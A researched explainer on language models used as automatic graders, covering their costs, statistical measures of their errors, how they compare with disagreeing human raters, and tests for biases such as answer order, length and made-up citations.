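# Language-model auto-raters: how automatic graders are biased, how their errors behave at scale, and how to correct them

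## Why do language models grade the work of other models?

An auto-rater is a large language model that grades the output of other models, in place of a person or an answer key. It receives a question, one or two answers, and instructions describing a good answer, and it returns a score, a pass or fail, or a choice between two answers. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues called the method "LLM-as-a-judge" in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023), and much of the literature still uses that name. Developers turned to it because models produce far more text than people have time to read, and much of that text has no answer key.

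Nobody needs an auto-rater when a program can check the answer. A program can check whether a multiple-choice answer is the right letter, or whether a software repair passes the project's tests. SWE-bench Verified, a widely used programming benchmark (a fixed set of test tasks), scores models by running such tests. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from the AI company Anthropic, lists speed, low cost and reproducibility among the strengths of these checks. However, they reject valid answers that take an unexpected form. In one flight-booking test, Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.5 used a loophole in the booking policy to find a better solution for the customer than the test's writers had foreseen, and the check recorded a failure.

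Exact scoring fails in two situations that are easy to confuse. The first is when the task is subjective. MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-part questions that Zheng and colleagues wrote to test chatbots, includes a request for "an engaging travel blog post about a recent trip to Hawaii". Many good posts could answer it without sharing a sentence, and two careful readers may well prefer different ones.

In other cases a right answer exists, but ground truth is sparse, meaning that few outputs come with a grade that counts as correct, whether from an answer key or from people who follow a stated procedure. For example, someone has to read a hospital record to find out whether a summary of it reports the patient's allergies correctly. *Automating Evaluation of AI Text Generation in Healthcare* (Croxford, Gao and colleagues, 2025) reports that one in five patients arrives at hospital with a record about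 as long as *Moby-Dick*, and that physicians needed ten minutes on average to grade one summary. Labelling by oncologists can cost up to $500 an hour, according to *Metric Match* (2026), and some of the tasks take several hours. A clinic that relies on human graders has to keep paying them, because model output varies from run to run and a safe reply today does not rule out an unsafe one next month.

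Many tasks have some parts that can be checked exactly and others that require judgment. In a market report, exact matching can check a company's quarterly revenue, but experts may disagree about whether the whole report is comprehensive.

### From word overlap to prompted models

Before 2023, researchers who wanted automatic scores for free text mostly counted shared words. BLEU, from 2002, measures how many of the word sequences in a machine translation also appear in a human reference translation. ROUGE, from 2004, does something similar for summaries but gives more weight to how much of the reference the summary recovers. Both take little compute and give the same result every time, but neither measures meaning. If the reference reads "The patient reports no chest pain", then "The patient reports severe chest pain" shares five of its six words but is dangerously wrong. "She says her chest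 does not hurt" is right but shares only one word. In medicine, Croxford and colleagues found in earlier work that ROUGE and similar scores correlate poorly with expert judgment.

Chatbots made the gap between test scores and usefulness hard to ignore. LLaMA-13B, a model from early 2023, scored 47.0 on MMLU, a large multiple-choice test. Vicuna-13B, a version with further training on conversations, scored a modestly higher 52.1. But when Zheng and colleagues had GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, grade the two models' open-ended answers out of ten, LLaMA averaged 2.61 and Vicuna 6.39. MMLU had missed most of what made Vicuna more useful to talk to. GPT-4 needed only a written instruction, with no special training, so a developer could switch it from grading travel writing to grading customer service by rewriting that instruction. Its choices agreed with human preferences more than 80%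 of the time, excluding ties.

By 2026 auto-raters had spread well beyond chatbot rankings. Medical benchmarks such as MedHELM rank models by automatic grades, and *Cross-paradigm audit of large language model judges for clinical text evaluation* notes that clinicians and hospital governance bodies may consult those rankings when they choose a model. Companies also use auto-raters to monitor products. LangChain, which sells tools for building AI agents (models that carry out tasks over many steps), found in its *State of Agent Engineering* survey that 53.3% of the organisations that ran evaluations used auto-raters and 59.8% used human review. Some 44.8% ran evaluations on live traffic. *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025) found that 74% of the deployed agents it studied still relied mainly on human evaluation, with auto-raters as a supplementary check.

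Automatic grading is also increasingly common in safety testing. The literature review in *AICompanionBench* (2026) found that most studies of automatic safety grading rely on a single model and do not test how reliable it is. Developers also use automatic grades to filter training data and provide a reward signal during training.

### One grading call, in three forms

You, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge*, write the basic operation as

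ŷ = J(x, C)

where x is the work under evaluation, C is everything else in the prompt, and ŷ is the verdict. Take the Hawaii question and the prompts that Zheng and colleagues published. The prompt opens by telling the model to be impartial. Next comes the rubric, the written list of criteria, which in this case is only a string of qualities: helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail. The question follows, and then the blog post, between markers that show where it begins and ends. The model writes a short explanation and finishes with its verdict in a fixed format, so that a program can pick it out and store it.

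Rubrics have since become more detailed. For HealthBench, OpenAI's test of medical replies, clinicians wrote criteria for each conversation, such as whether the reply names the drug and the dose. The auto-rater marks each criterion as met or unmet.

In a pairwise comparison, the prompt contains two blog posts and the grader picks A, B or a tie. This suits subjective work, where it is often easier to say which of two posts is better than to score either one. But the number of comparisons grows quickly, because n models make n(n − 1)/2 pairs. Ten models make 45 pairs and a hundred make 4,950. On 80 questions, that means 3,600 and 396,000 grading calls, before any repeats with the answers in the opposite order. The result is also only relative, so post A can win even when both posts are bad.

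Single-answer grading puts one answer in the prompt and asks for a score, here from 1 to 10, or for a pass or fail. Grading a hundred models on 80 questions then takes only 8,000 calls, but this method loses fine distinctions between answers. In *To Jev or Not to Jev*, Subramanian (2026) had several auto-raters score sixteen answers to each question from 1 to 6, and on average between 10 and 15 of the sixteen tied for the top score. A scale from 1 to 100 reduced the tie to between two and four answers. Scores also tend to shift when the grader changes, as Zheng and colleagues warned, because one model may give a 7 where another gives an 8. A team that upgrades its auto-rater halfway through a year can see its product's scores rise or fall even though the product hasn't changed.

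Reference-guided grading adds a correct or exemplary answer to either form. Another MT-Bench question gives f(x) = 4x³ − 9x − 14 and asks for f(2). With the reference answer, 0, in the prompt, the auto-rater only has to compare two numbers instead of solving the problem. A person or a stronger model has to write the reference, but the same one can be used to grade every answer to that question. References help only when a question has one right answer. In Subramanian's tests, one small auto-rater was right 28% of the time with a reference and 50% with a checklist on questions about following precise instructions, which many different texts can satisfy. Grading a post about Hawaii against a reference post could repeat an old fault of BLEU, which rewards text for resembling the reference.

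### The kinds of auto-rater

The simplest auto-rater is a prompted model, a general-purpose chatbot with grading instructions. A reasoning model works through the problem at length before giving a verdict, which costs more and takes longer. A fine-tuned grader is a model, often a small one, that developers have trained further on graded examples. Croxford and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B this way and raised its agreement with physicians from 0.33 to 0.56, where 1 is perfect agreement. A reward model gives an answer a single score, usually with no explanation, and developers use it mainly as a training signal.

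Typed decision models, the newest kind, return a probability for each allowed answer, such as "yes" and "no", and write no text. The company TypeSafe introduced the first, Jev, in September 2026, and dozens more were available within weeks.

An agent with tools can run code, open files or search the web before it decides on a grade. You et al. argue that some work can only be graded properly this way, because the decisive evidence is outside the prompt. In an example from Anthropic's guide, a booking agent may end a conversation by saying that the flight is booked, but success depends on whether the reservation exists in the database.

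### What a grade costs

Prices depend heavily on the task, so they are most useful to compare between graders of the same material. Williams, Rutunda and colleagues (2026), in *Human evaluators vs. LLM-as-a-Judge*, had six clinicians and five auto-raters grade replies to questions from community health workers in Rwanda. *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (2026) covers a related task, in which crowd workers decided whether "they" in a sentence meant one person or several. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, compared Jev with three low-priced language models on about 5,000 judgments, each on a single rubric criterion.

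| Grader | Material | Price per 1,000 grades | Time per grade | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinicians | Replies to Rwandan health workers | $9,170 | – | Williams and colleagues |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | The same replies | $118–122 | – | Williams and colleagues |
| Physicians | Summaries of patient records | – | about 600 s | Croxford and colleagues |
| o3-mini | The same summaries | about $50 | 22 s | Croxford and colleagues |
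| Crowd workers | Meaning of "they" | $410 | 36–72 s | *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* |
| GPT-5.6 with reasoning | Which of two answers is correct | $6.76 | 2.7 s | Subramanian |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | Which answer is better | $0.07–0.29 | 1.0 s | Subramanian |
| Low-priced language models | One rubric criterion | $0.37–4.10 | – | Rao and Callison-Burch |
| Jev | One rubric criterion | $0.013 | – | Rao and Callison-Burch |

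In the Rwandan study, even the most expensive auto-rater was 75 times cheaper than the clinicians. Grading a million replies would cost roughly $120,000 with that auto-rater and more than $9 million with clinicians. *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026), a study of hate-speech labelling, found a similar gap, with a label costing 8.3 cents from a crowd worker and a tenth of a cent from GPT-5.2. Speed differs as much between machines as between machines and people. Jev finished its roughly 5,000 judgments in 29 seconds, while the language models took between 14 and 105 minutes.

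A shared reference answer also makes careful grading cheaper. In Subramanian's tests, GPT-5.6 wrote one reference answer per question and Jev checked sixteen answers against it, for a total of half a cent. Having GPT-5.6 reason about each of the sixteen cost 8.3 cents. On questions with a single right answer, the two methods picked a correct answer about equally often.

These figures probably understate both costs somewhat. The crowd workers' price more than doubles, to $933 per 1,000, if we count only usable labels. The models' list price is only what the vendor charges. The study gives no figure for the true cost of its models' labels, but notes that running models on a university cluster would have cost more than was spent. More importantly, a cheap grade is good value only if it is a good substitute for the expensive one, and the best auto-rater in Rwanda matched the clinicians on just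 four of eleven criteria.

### Two ways to be wrong

An auto-rater that marks answers correct or incorrect can fail a correct answer or pass an incorrect one. Suppose it grades 100 answers, 60 of which are truly correct.

| | Marked correct | Marked incorrect | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truly correct | 54 | 6 | 60 |
| Truly incorrect | 12 | 28 | 40 |
| Total | 66 | 34 | 100 |

Sensitivity is the share of truly correct answers that the auto-rater marks correct: 54 out of 60, or 90%. Specificity is the share of truly incorrect answers that it marks incorrect: 28 out of 40, or 70%. Youden's J combines them:

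J = sensitivity + specificity − 1 = 0.9 + 0.7 − 1 = 0.6

A perfect grader has a J of 1, and a useless one has a J of 0. This auto-rater's J of 0.6 is also the difference between its pass rates for good answers (90%) and bad answers (30%).

The agreement rate, the share of items on which the auto-rater and people give the same grade, is the more familiar figure. Here it is 82%, if people's grades are the ground truth. It can be very misleading when most answers are correct. If 90 of 100 answers are correct, a program that passes everything reaches 90% agreement, even though its specificity and J are both zero.

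Grading errors also affect the overall score. In the table, the auto-rater passes 66 answers when only 60 deserved to pass. If it overshoots by about six points on batch after batch, that is bias, an error in the same direction across many grades, and averaging does not remove it. If the count varies by chance around its usual level, that is noise, which averages out as the number of grades grows. An auto-rater can have little of one and a lot of the other. In the Rwandan study, the auto-raters gave nearly the same scores each time when they graded the same replies three times. But the odds of a higher rating from Gemini 2.5 Pro were almost six times those from the clinicians, while the odds from GPT-5 were a third of the clinicians', and grading the replies more times would not have removed these differences.

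*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) reports that most evaluation pipelines nonetheless either treat automatic grades as ground truth or adjust them using rules of thumb. To do better, a developer has to estimate sensitivity and specificity. Both depend on the row totals in the table, so someone must first determine which 60 answers were correct.

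## What counts as a correct grade when people disagree?

For a blog post about Hawaii, the only evidence of the correct grade is readers' opinions, and readers disagree. Researchers usually compare how often the auto-rater agrees with a person to how often two people agree with each other. If the two rates are about the same, the auto-rater looks like a fair substitute for a human grader.

### The MT-Bench experiment

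The founding evidence for auto-raters is a 2023 study by Zheng and colleagues that compared GPT-4's grades with human votes. Six chatbots, from LLaMA-13B to GPT-4, answered the 80 MT-Bench questions, and 58 people, mostly graduate students, cast about 3,000 votes on which of two anonymous answers was better. The team also sampled 3,000 votes from Chatbot Arena, a public website where visitors put a question to two unnamed chatbots and vote for the better reply. GPT-4 graded the same pairs. The MT-Bench figures below are for the first part of each question.

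| Who agrees with whom | Ties included | Ties excluded |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 and an MT-Bench voter | 66% | 85% |
| Two MT-Bench voters | 63% | 81% |
| GPT-4 and an Arena visitor | 64% | 87% |
| Two random choices | 33% | 50% |

GPT-4 agreed with the voters slightly more often than the voters agreed with each other. The paper concluded that a strong model can match human preferences as well as another human does, but some features of the experiment make GPT-4 look better than it is.

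The usually quoted figures of 85% and 87% leave out every tie and every pair on which GPT-4 picked a different winner when the answers swapped places. On MT-Bench this removes more than a third of the comparisons, probably the hardest ones.

The arithmetic is also a little unfair to people. If three people vote A, A and B, only one of the three possible pairs agrees, so human agreement is one third. If GPT-4 votes A, it agrees with two of the three people, or two thirds. A grader that always sides with the majority will therefore outscore the people. Zheng and colleagues pointed this out and reported a tougher standard, the rate at which individual voters agree with the majority. That rate was 81% with ties and 90% without, compared with 66% and 85% for GPT-4. This standard may be somewhat too high if each voter's own vote counts towards the majority.

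Finally, many of the pairs were easy to judge. Agreement between GPT-4 and people rose from about 70% for closely matched chatbots to nearly 100% for very unequal ones. Two versions of a team's own product are usually closely matched, so a team choosing between them should expect agreement nearer 70%.

The experiment supports using a strong model to estimate which of two clearly different chatbots people will find more helpful. It provides little evidence about safety, which the study largely left aside, or about accuracy, relevance or creativity taken separately, because each vote combined them into one choice.

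### Agreement, kappa and Youden's J

Another weakness of raw agreement, especially for pass/fail grades, is that it depends on how many of the answers are good. This is why the program that passes everything reached 90% agreement on a batch with 90 good answers out of 100.

Cohen's kappa, a common alternative, subtracts the agreement that two graders would reach by chance:

κ = (p₀ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

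Here p₀ is the observed agreement, and pₑ is the agreement we would expect if both graders kept their overall pass rates but assigned grades at random. People pass 90% of the answers and the program passes 100%, so pₑ = 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9. The observed agreement is also 0.9, so κ = 0, the same value as Youden's J.

The two measures differ for a grader that does better than chance, such as the earlier auto-rater with a J of 0.6. The table shows its results on two batches with different shares of good answers.

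| Grader | Good answers | Agreement | κ | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passes everything | 90 of 100 | 90% | 0 | 0 |
| Sensitivity 90%, specificity 70% | 90 of 100 | 88% | 0.47 | 0.6 |
| The same grader | 60 of 100 | 82% | 0.62 | 0.6 |

On the batch with 90 good answers, the useless program has higher raw agreement than the useful auto-rater. Kappa puts them in the right order, but it moves from 0.47 to 0.62 when the batch changes, even though the auto-rater is as good as before, while J stays at 0.6.

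Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, argue that J is the right measure for choosing an auto-rater, because teams mostly use auto-raters to compare models. If a share x of a model's answers is truly good, the auto-rater will report a pass rate of

y = sensitivity × x + (1 − specificity) × (1 − x)

Suppose one model gives good answers 80% of the time and another 70%. The auto-rater in the table reports 78% and 72%. The reported gap is six points, which is the true gap of ten points multiplied by J. A grader with a J of 0.2 would report a gap of two points, which a small test could easily miss. The formula assumes that the auto-rater makes errors at the same rate on both models. If it is more lenient with one of them, it can rank the models in the wrong order even when its agreement is high.

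Collot and colleagues give an example with 1,000 responses, 83 of which broke a safety policy. One grader missed 20 of the violations and another missed 36. The grader that missed more had higher raw agreement, 90% against 85%, because it raised fewer false alarms on the many harmless responses. But it had a lower Youden's J, 0.49 against 0.61. They also simulated 100,000 choices among three graders with random error rates. Choosing by J found the grader that ranked models best 75.2% of the time, compared with 67.5% for raw agreement. They recommend reporting J as "balanced accuracy", the average of sensitivity and specificity, which always puts graders in the same order. For pairwise comparisons, they consider raw agreement good enough, because neither "A" nor "B" is rare.

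J weights missed violations and false alarms equally, so a team that fears one much more than the other should look at sensitivity and specificity separately. A more fundamental limitation is that J requires ground truth. Collot and colleagues reject kappa partly because it measures consistency between two graders rather than accuracy against the correct label. That argument is convincing when a correct label exists, but when people disagree, someone has to construct the label first, usually by majority vote.

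### When several grades are reasonable

When a voter in the MT-Bench study disagreed with GPT-4, Zheng and colleagues showed the voter GPT-4's explanation. Voters called the explanation reasonable in 75% of cases and were willing to change their choice in 34%. This suggests that many people who pick one grade would accept another, though some of the voters may just have given way to a fluent argument.

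*Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) examines how indeterminate ratings affect the choice of an auto-rater. A rating is indeterminate when a single rater could defend more than one grade. For example, a joking insult may be toxic from a stranger but harmless between friends, so a rater who cannot see the context may find both labels reasonable. Most rating tasks still require the rater to pick one.

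Forcing raters to choose one label loses information that nobody can recover afterwards. Suppose 100 people label two comments, and each comment gets 40 votes for "toxic" and 60 for "not toxic". On the first comment, everyone is sure. On the second, 20 people are sure that it is toxic, 40 are sure that it is not, and 40 find both labels reasonable and split evenly when they have to choose. Both comments are "not toxic" by majority vote, but 60 people think "toxic" is a reasonable label for the second comment, against 40 for the first. A moderator who wants to remove comments that most people think could reasonably be called toxic should remove only the second, but can't identify it from the recorded votes because they are the same for both comments.

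Auto-raters also face items where more than one grade could apply, and each tends to choose among those grades in its own way. Guerdan and colleagues asked models to rate the fluency of summaries, both by picking one grade and by listing every grade that could apply. When a model picked a negative grade, it also listed a positive one in 10% to 53% of cases, depending on the model. An auto-rater can therefore accept exactly the same grades as people do for an item and still lose points for picking a different one.

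Forcing raters to choose a single label can change which auto-rater looks best. On a toxicity task with eight models, Claude Sonnet 3.5 came first and Mistral Small seventh when the team scored the models on forced choices. When the team counted every label a rater would accept, Mistral Small came first, and Claude Sonnet 3.5 was 30% worse at matching people's decisions about what to block. Across 11 tasks and nine models, the final version of the study found that the usual forced-choice method can select an auto-rater that performs up to 31% worse than the one chosen using all acceptable labels.

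These percentages depend on an assumption about which other labels people would have accepted, because the existing datasets contained only forced choices. Guerdan and colleagues varied how often people would accept another label over the range they had measured in the auto-raters. The study shows that serious misrankings are possible under plausible conditions, but not how common they are. Either way, the remedy takes little work. A task can include a "maybe" option for raters to use whenever both labels fit. If that is impossible, raters can tick every label that applies. For a dataset that already exists, about 100 items rated both ways were enough to recover most of the benefit.

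### The alternative annotator test

Another option when people disagree is to test whether the auto-rater could replace one of them, rather than look for the correct grade. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) turns this idea into a statistical procedure. It needs at least three people and between 50 and 100 items that they have all graded.

Call the people Ana, Ben and Carla. The procedure leaves out Carla, then scores her grade and the auto-rater's grade on each item by how well each matches Ana's and Ben's. If Ana and Ben both say "good", Carla says "bad" and the auto-rater says "good", the auto-rater wins that item. If both match equally well, the item counts for both. Suppose the auto-rater does at least as well as Carla on 78% of the items, and Carla does at least as well as the auto-rater on 85%. Carla is the better match, but she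 is far more expensive, so the test subtracts an allowance, ε, from her figure. With an ε of 0.2, her 85% becomes 65%. If the auto-rater's lead over that reduced figure is statistically significant, it beats Carla. The procedure then does the same for Ben and Ana in turn, and corrects for running several tests at once. The auto-rater passes if it beats at least half of the people.

Calderon and colleagues set the allowance at 0.1 for crowd workers and 0.2 for experts, because experts cost more. The test is therefore most lenient where human judgment is most valuable, and an auto-rater can pass even if it matches the group less well than every person in it does.

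Even so, the 2024 models that Calderon and colleagues tested did not always pass. At least one model passed with some form of prompting on nine of ten datasets, but none passed on MT-Bench. GPT-4o matched the majority of experts on 68% of the comparisons there but beat none of the three experts under the test. Each comparison had only about two human grades, which may partly explain this result, but it is still much less favorable to model graders than the one from 2023.

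The test is also hard to use with crowd workers, because it needs the same people to grade every item and crowd workers often grade a few and leave. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, November 2026) presents a version that works with any three human grades per item. It repeatedly draws a random sample of items, replaces one of the three grades on each with the auto-rater's, and measures whether agreement within the panel falls. It measures agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is similar to kappa but allows more than two graders, with 0 meaning chance agreement and 1 meaning perfect agreement. The auto-rater passes if it is unlikely to increase disagreement, which is 1 minus alpha, by more than a tenth. For example, if alpha is 0.60 among people, disagreement can rise from 0.40 to 0.44, so the mixed panel's alpha has to stay above 0.56.

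Omar and colleagues applied this to 18 models and 20 datasets of text, images, audio and video. With standard prompts, the auto-rater passed in 35.3% of 201 combinations of model and dataset. With the best of up to five prompting methods for each combination, it passed in 47.3%, though that figure is somewhat too high because the best method was picked after seeing the results. Gemini 3.1 Pro did best, passing on 16 of the 20 datasets with at least one method, while GPT-5.6 Terra passed on 8 of 17.

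The task mattered a great deal, as the agreement figures for Gemini 3.1 Pro show.

| Dataset | Three people | Two people and Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| CEBaB (sentiment in restaurant reviews) | 0.72 | 0.79 |
| SummEval (quality of summaries) | 0.60 | 0.65 |
| Scruples (moral judgments) | 0.38 | 0.45 |
| MultiPref (preferences between chatbot answers) | 0.28 | 0.33 |
| DICES-350 (safety of chatbot conversations) | 0.20 | 0.14 |
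| Persuasion | 0.31 | 0.06 |
| Loneliness | 0.90 | 0.57 |

Every model passed on the restaurant reviews, and none passed on persuasion or loneliness. Auto-raters can do poorly even where people agree. People agreed almost perfectly on the loneliness dataset, but adding any of the models lowered agreement to 0.61 or less.

Passing the test means little when people barely agree with each other. In simulations, a grader that answered at random began to pass once human agreement fell below 0.1, so Omar and colleagues advise against using the test when agreement is below 0.2. Agreement was below 0.2 in most of their datasets of preferences between AI outputs. The test worked well on a set of small photographs, where they could check it against true labels. Eight of the nine combinations of model and prompt that were at least as accurate as people passed, and none of the 36 less accurate ones did.

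### How agreement varies by field

Auto-raters come closest to experts when the experts have precise criteria. In *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026), five experts and an auto-rater checked formulas that models proposed as scientific laws. Kappa between the auto-rater and the experts' combined label was 0.77 for whether the model had memorised the law, compared with 0.62 to 0.88 between pairs of experts. For whether the law was valid, it was 0.82, compared with 0.82 to 0.91 between pairs of experts.

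Results in medicine are more mixed. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), a review, found 13 studies that reported raw agreement with experts. Agreement ranged from 66% to 96%, with a median of 83%, but these figures depend on what counts as agreeing. In one of the studies, an auto-rater matched at least one expert 83% of the time but the majority only 51% of the time.

The choice of expert can matter as much as the choice of auto-rater. In *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026), two clinicians graded the same 50 answers, and one considered 52% appropriate while the other considered 70% appropriate. All four auto-raters were more lenient than the stricter clinician. Whether they were too lenient depends on which clinician was right, and 50 answers are too few to tell how general the pattern is.

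*Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* (2026) found that a panel of auto-raters followed the original expert panels' scores more closely than a second group of human experts did. But the second group rescored only 30 cases, while the auto-raters scored 300.

The evidence from law is thinner and less encouraging. In *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques* (2026), several open models rated whether extracts from European Court of Human Rights cases explained a predicted outcome. Their agreement with a legal expert was fair at best (kappa between 0.2 and 0.4). The study used only 30 documents, and because it had a single expert, it cannot show whether a second lawyer would have agreed with the first more closely than the models did.

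Experts agree only weakly when they grade answers to executive decision problems. For *EuroExec* (Arnal, Denfir and colleagues, 2026), 47 business experts wrote 413 realistic problems, such as a personnel decision in Germany that has to go through the works council. Two experts then independently graded six models' answers to each problem, which took more than 4,000 hours in total. Agreement between rankings was measured with Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical orders and 0 for unrelated ones. Between two experts, it was only 0.34 to 0.43, depending on the grading method. Between individual experts and DeepSeek v4-Pro, the only auto-rater in the study, it was 0.47 to 0.51.

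Arnal and colleagues call this advantage an artefact, because the auto-rater exaggerated the differences between models. On a five-point scale, the experts' averages ran from 3.04 for the weakest model to 4.14 for the strongest, and the auto-rater's ran from 2.72 to 4.54. This explanation is incomplete, since tau depends only on order, and stretching a scale doesn't change the order except by breaking ties. It seems more likely that the auto-rater's scores were less idiosyncratic than any single expert's, and so closer to the middle of the group. Its average scores put all six models in the same order as the experts' did, but it credited the weakest model with 27% of the required points, where the experts gave 38%. A company could have used it to pick the best model, but not to decide whether a model meets a fixed standard.

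### Should an auto-rater imitate the average person?

Calderon and colleagues prove that the best possible auto-rater under their alternative annotator test always returns the majority vote, or the mean when grades are numbers. There is a good case for this, because individual graders get tired and misread instructions, and the average of several is usually steadier than any one of them. For *The Alien Space of Science* (2026), experts compared pairs of research reports, and two experts agreed only 58% of the time. The auto-rater agreed with individual experts 68% of the time and with the majority on eight of the ten pairs. Ten pairs are very few, but the pattern is the same as in MT-Bench and EuroExec. The average user is also the right target when a developer wants to know which chatbot most users will prefer.

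Others hold that agreement with people is not enough, and that an auto-rater must be validated separately for each quality it measures and each use of its grades. *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* says that agreement among graders "establishes reliability, not validity". People and auto-raters can make the same mistake, and Omar and colleagues acknowledge that no test based only on human grades can detect this. *AI Consilium* (2026), a benchmark of medical second opinions, recommends checking an auto-rater against physicians on every criterion, because good agreement on factual completeness does not guarantee the same on safety.

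Calderon and colleagues' results for individual criteria show patterns that an overall score would have hidden. On images of skin lesions, every model they tried passed the test on colour, but the models struggled with asymmetry and irregular borders. On replies offering emotional support to queer teenagers, all the models passed on sensitivity, and all failed on four of the other nine criteria.

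Averaging can also hide the opinions of a minority. Omar and colleagues simulated a large and a small group of graders with different opinions. An auto-rater that followed the large group usually passed the test, while one that followed the small group rarely did when the large group dominated the pool. If the small group is, say, the people a toxic comment targets, it may be wrong to pass an auto-rater that follows the large group. Omar and colleagues suggest running the test separately for each group, or using a stricter version that also fails an auto-rater if it makes the panel agree too much.

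The demand for separate checks is the stronger position for most practical purposes, even when the average is the right target. Gemini 3.1 Pro's 16 passes out of 20 are weak evidence about whether it would pass on a hospital's own discharge summaries. Finding out takes fairly little grading, since Omar and colleagues found that about 100 items with three human grades each are often enough. Many teams do much less. *A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework* (2026) found that 13 of 49 studies used no human experts to validate the auto-rater, and another 21 used one to four. A study with only one expert cannot measure how much experts disagree, so it cannot distinguish an auto-rater's mistake from an ordinary difference of opinion.

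## How much do order, length, tone and formatting sway a grade?

A team can find some of an auto-rater's errors without human grades. In a perturbation test, the team changes one feature of the prompt that should not matter, such as the order of the two answers, and counts how many verdicts change. If the auto-rater prefers whichever of two blog posts about Hawaii comes first, the team knows that at least one verdict is wrong without having to decide which post is better.

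### Telling bias from chance

Auto-raters sometimes change their verdicts even when the prompt stays the same. Casu, Battiato and Cavallaro (2026), in *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges*, gave Claude Haiku 4.5 the same 438 comparisons twice, and its verdict changed on 116 of them. If they had swapped the order of the answers in the second run, they could easily have blamed all the changes on the swap.

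Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, deal with this by comparing two rates. The robustness rate is the share of verdicts that stay the same after the change to the prompt. The consistency rate is the share that stay the same when the grader simply receives the original prompt again. The difference between them is the excess:

excess = consistency rate − robustness rate

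Suppose an auto-rater changes 10 of 100 verdicts when it grades the same answers again, so its consistency rate is 90%. Adding a made-up citation to one answer in each pair would, on its own, change 20 of the 100 verdicts. Chance reverses about 2 of those 20, because a verdict that flips twice between A and B ends up where it started, and changes about 8 of the other 80. In total, 18 + 8 = 26 verdicts change, so the robustness rate is 74%. The excess is 90 − 74 = 16 points.

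The raw count of 26 overstates the effect of the citation, and the excess understates it a little. If q is the share of verdicts that the citation alone would change, and chance acts independently of it, then

excess = q × (2 × consistency rate − 1)

which here is 20 × 0.8 = 16. For a perfectly consistent grader, the excess equals q. The measure can therefore miss a small bias in an erratic grader. It should not report a bias that isn't there, as long as chance changes verdicts equally often on the altered and the original prompts.

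A small excess can be statistically significant without being important. Lukassen and colleagues count an excess as a bias only when its whole 95% confidence interval lies above 5 verdicts in 100. They ran 11 such tests on each of eight typed decision models. The excess was significant in 81 of the 88 combinations, but only 43 met the stricter criterion.

### What the tests of 2023 found

In an early test, Zheng and colleagues had GPT-3.5 answer each MT-Bench question twice, then asked three auto-raters to compare the two answers in both orders. GPT-4 kept its verdict in 65.0% of the pairs, GPT-3.5 in 46.2% and Claude-v1 in 23.8%. Most of the changes favoured whichever answer came first, and Claude-v1 chose that answer in both orders in 75.0% of the pairs. Part of this bias came from the assistants' labels rather than their positions, since Claude-v1 kept its verdict in 56.2% of the pairs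 when the team renamed the assistants in the prompt.

This was a hard test, because the same model had written both answers and people could not always tell which was better. The figures also include any changes that would have occurred if the comparison had been repeated in the same order. They show that order often decided close calls, but not how often it would decide between clearly different answers.

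To test for length bias, Zheng and colleagues took 23 answers that contained a numbered list. They had GPT-4 reword each list without adding information, then put the new version before the original, so that five points became ten. GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1 each preferred the padded answer 91.3% of the time, compared with 8.7% for GPT-4. This was an early sign that stronger models might resist some of these cues.

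### The CALM benchmark

Over the next two years, researchers described many more cues that sway auto-raters. In 2025, Ye and colleagues published CALM (Comprehensive Assessment of Language Model Judge Biases), which collects twelve biases.

| Bias | What changes |
|---|---|
| Position | The two answers swap places |
| Verbosity | An answer gains padding without new information |
| Authority | An answer gains a made-up book reference, web address or quotation |
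| Sentiment | An answer takes on a cheerful, sad, angry or fearful tone |
| Bandwagon | The prompt claims that most people prefer one of the answers |
| Compassion fade | Names of well-known models replace "Assistant A" and "Assistant B" |
| Distraction | The prompt mentions that one assistant loves pasta |
| Diversity | The prompt gives one assistant a social identity, such as "refugee" |
| Fallacy oversight | The reasoning becomes nonsense, but the final result stays right |
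| Chain of thought | The grader has to reason before it gives a verdict |
| Self-enhancement | The grader rates its own answers alongside those of other models |
| Refinement awareness | The grader learns that an answer is a revised version |

The fallacy-oversight test breaks the reasoning in the better answer. This makes the answer worse, so the grader errs if it keeps its verdict, whereas in most of the other tests it errs if it changes its verdict.

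### The rerun of October 2026

The graders in CALM are now old. In October 2026, Lukassen and colleagues reran nine of its tests on five language models from 2026: GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5, Claude Haiku 5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Qwen3.8-27B. They also tested eight typed decision models, including Jev, and, for comparison, two graders from the original study, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o. They left out the last three biases in the table because these concern the grader's own reasoning or answers, and typed decision models write neither.

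The rerun used two question sets from CALM. The first has 533 maths and science problems, each with two correct answers that GPT-4 Turbo wrote, one clear and one rambling. In a problem about the price of a pen, the clear answer does the subtraction in plain sentences, while the rambling one concludes that "it's like the pen's a dollar, dude". The second set has 439 questions on topics from programming to role play, each with a preferred and a rejected answer from existing preference data. Each grader received 13,251 altered prompts. It also received 972 original prompts twice, to measure its consistency. All of the prompts included an instruction to ignore the order and length of the answers and the names of the assistants.

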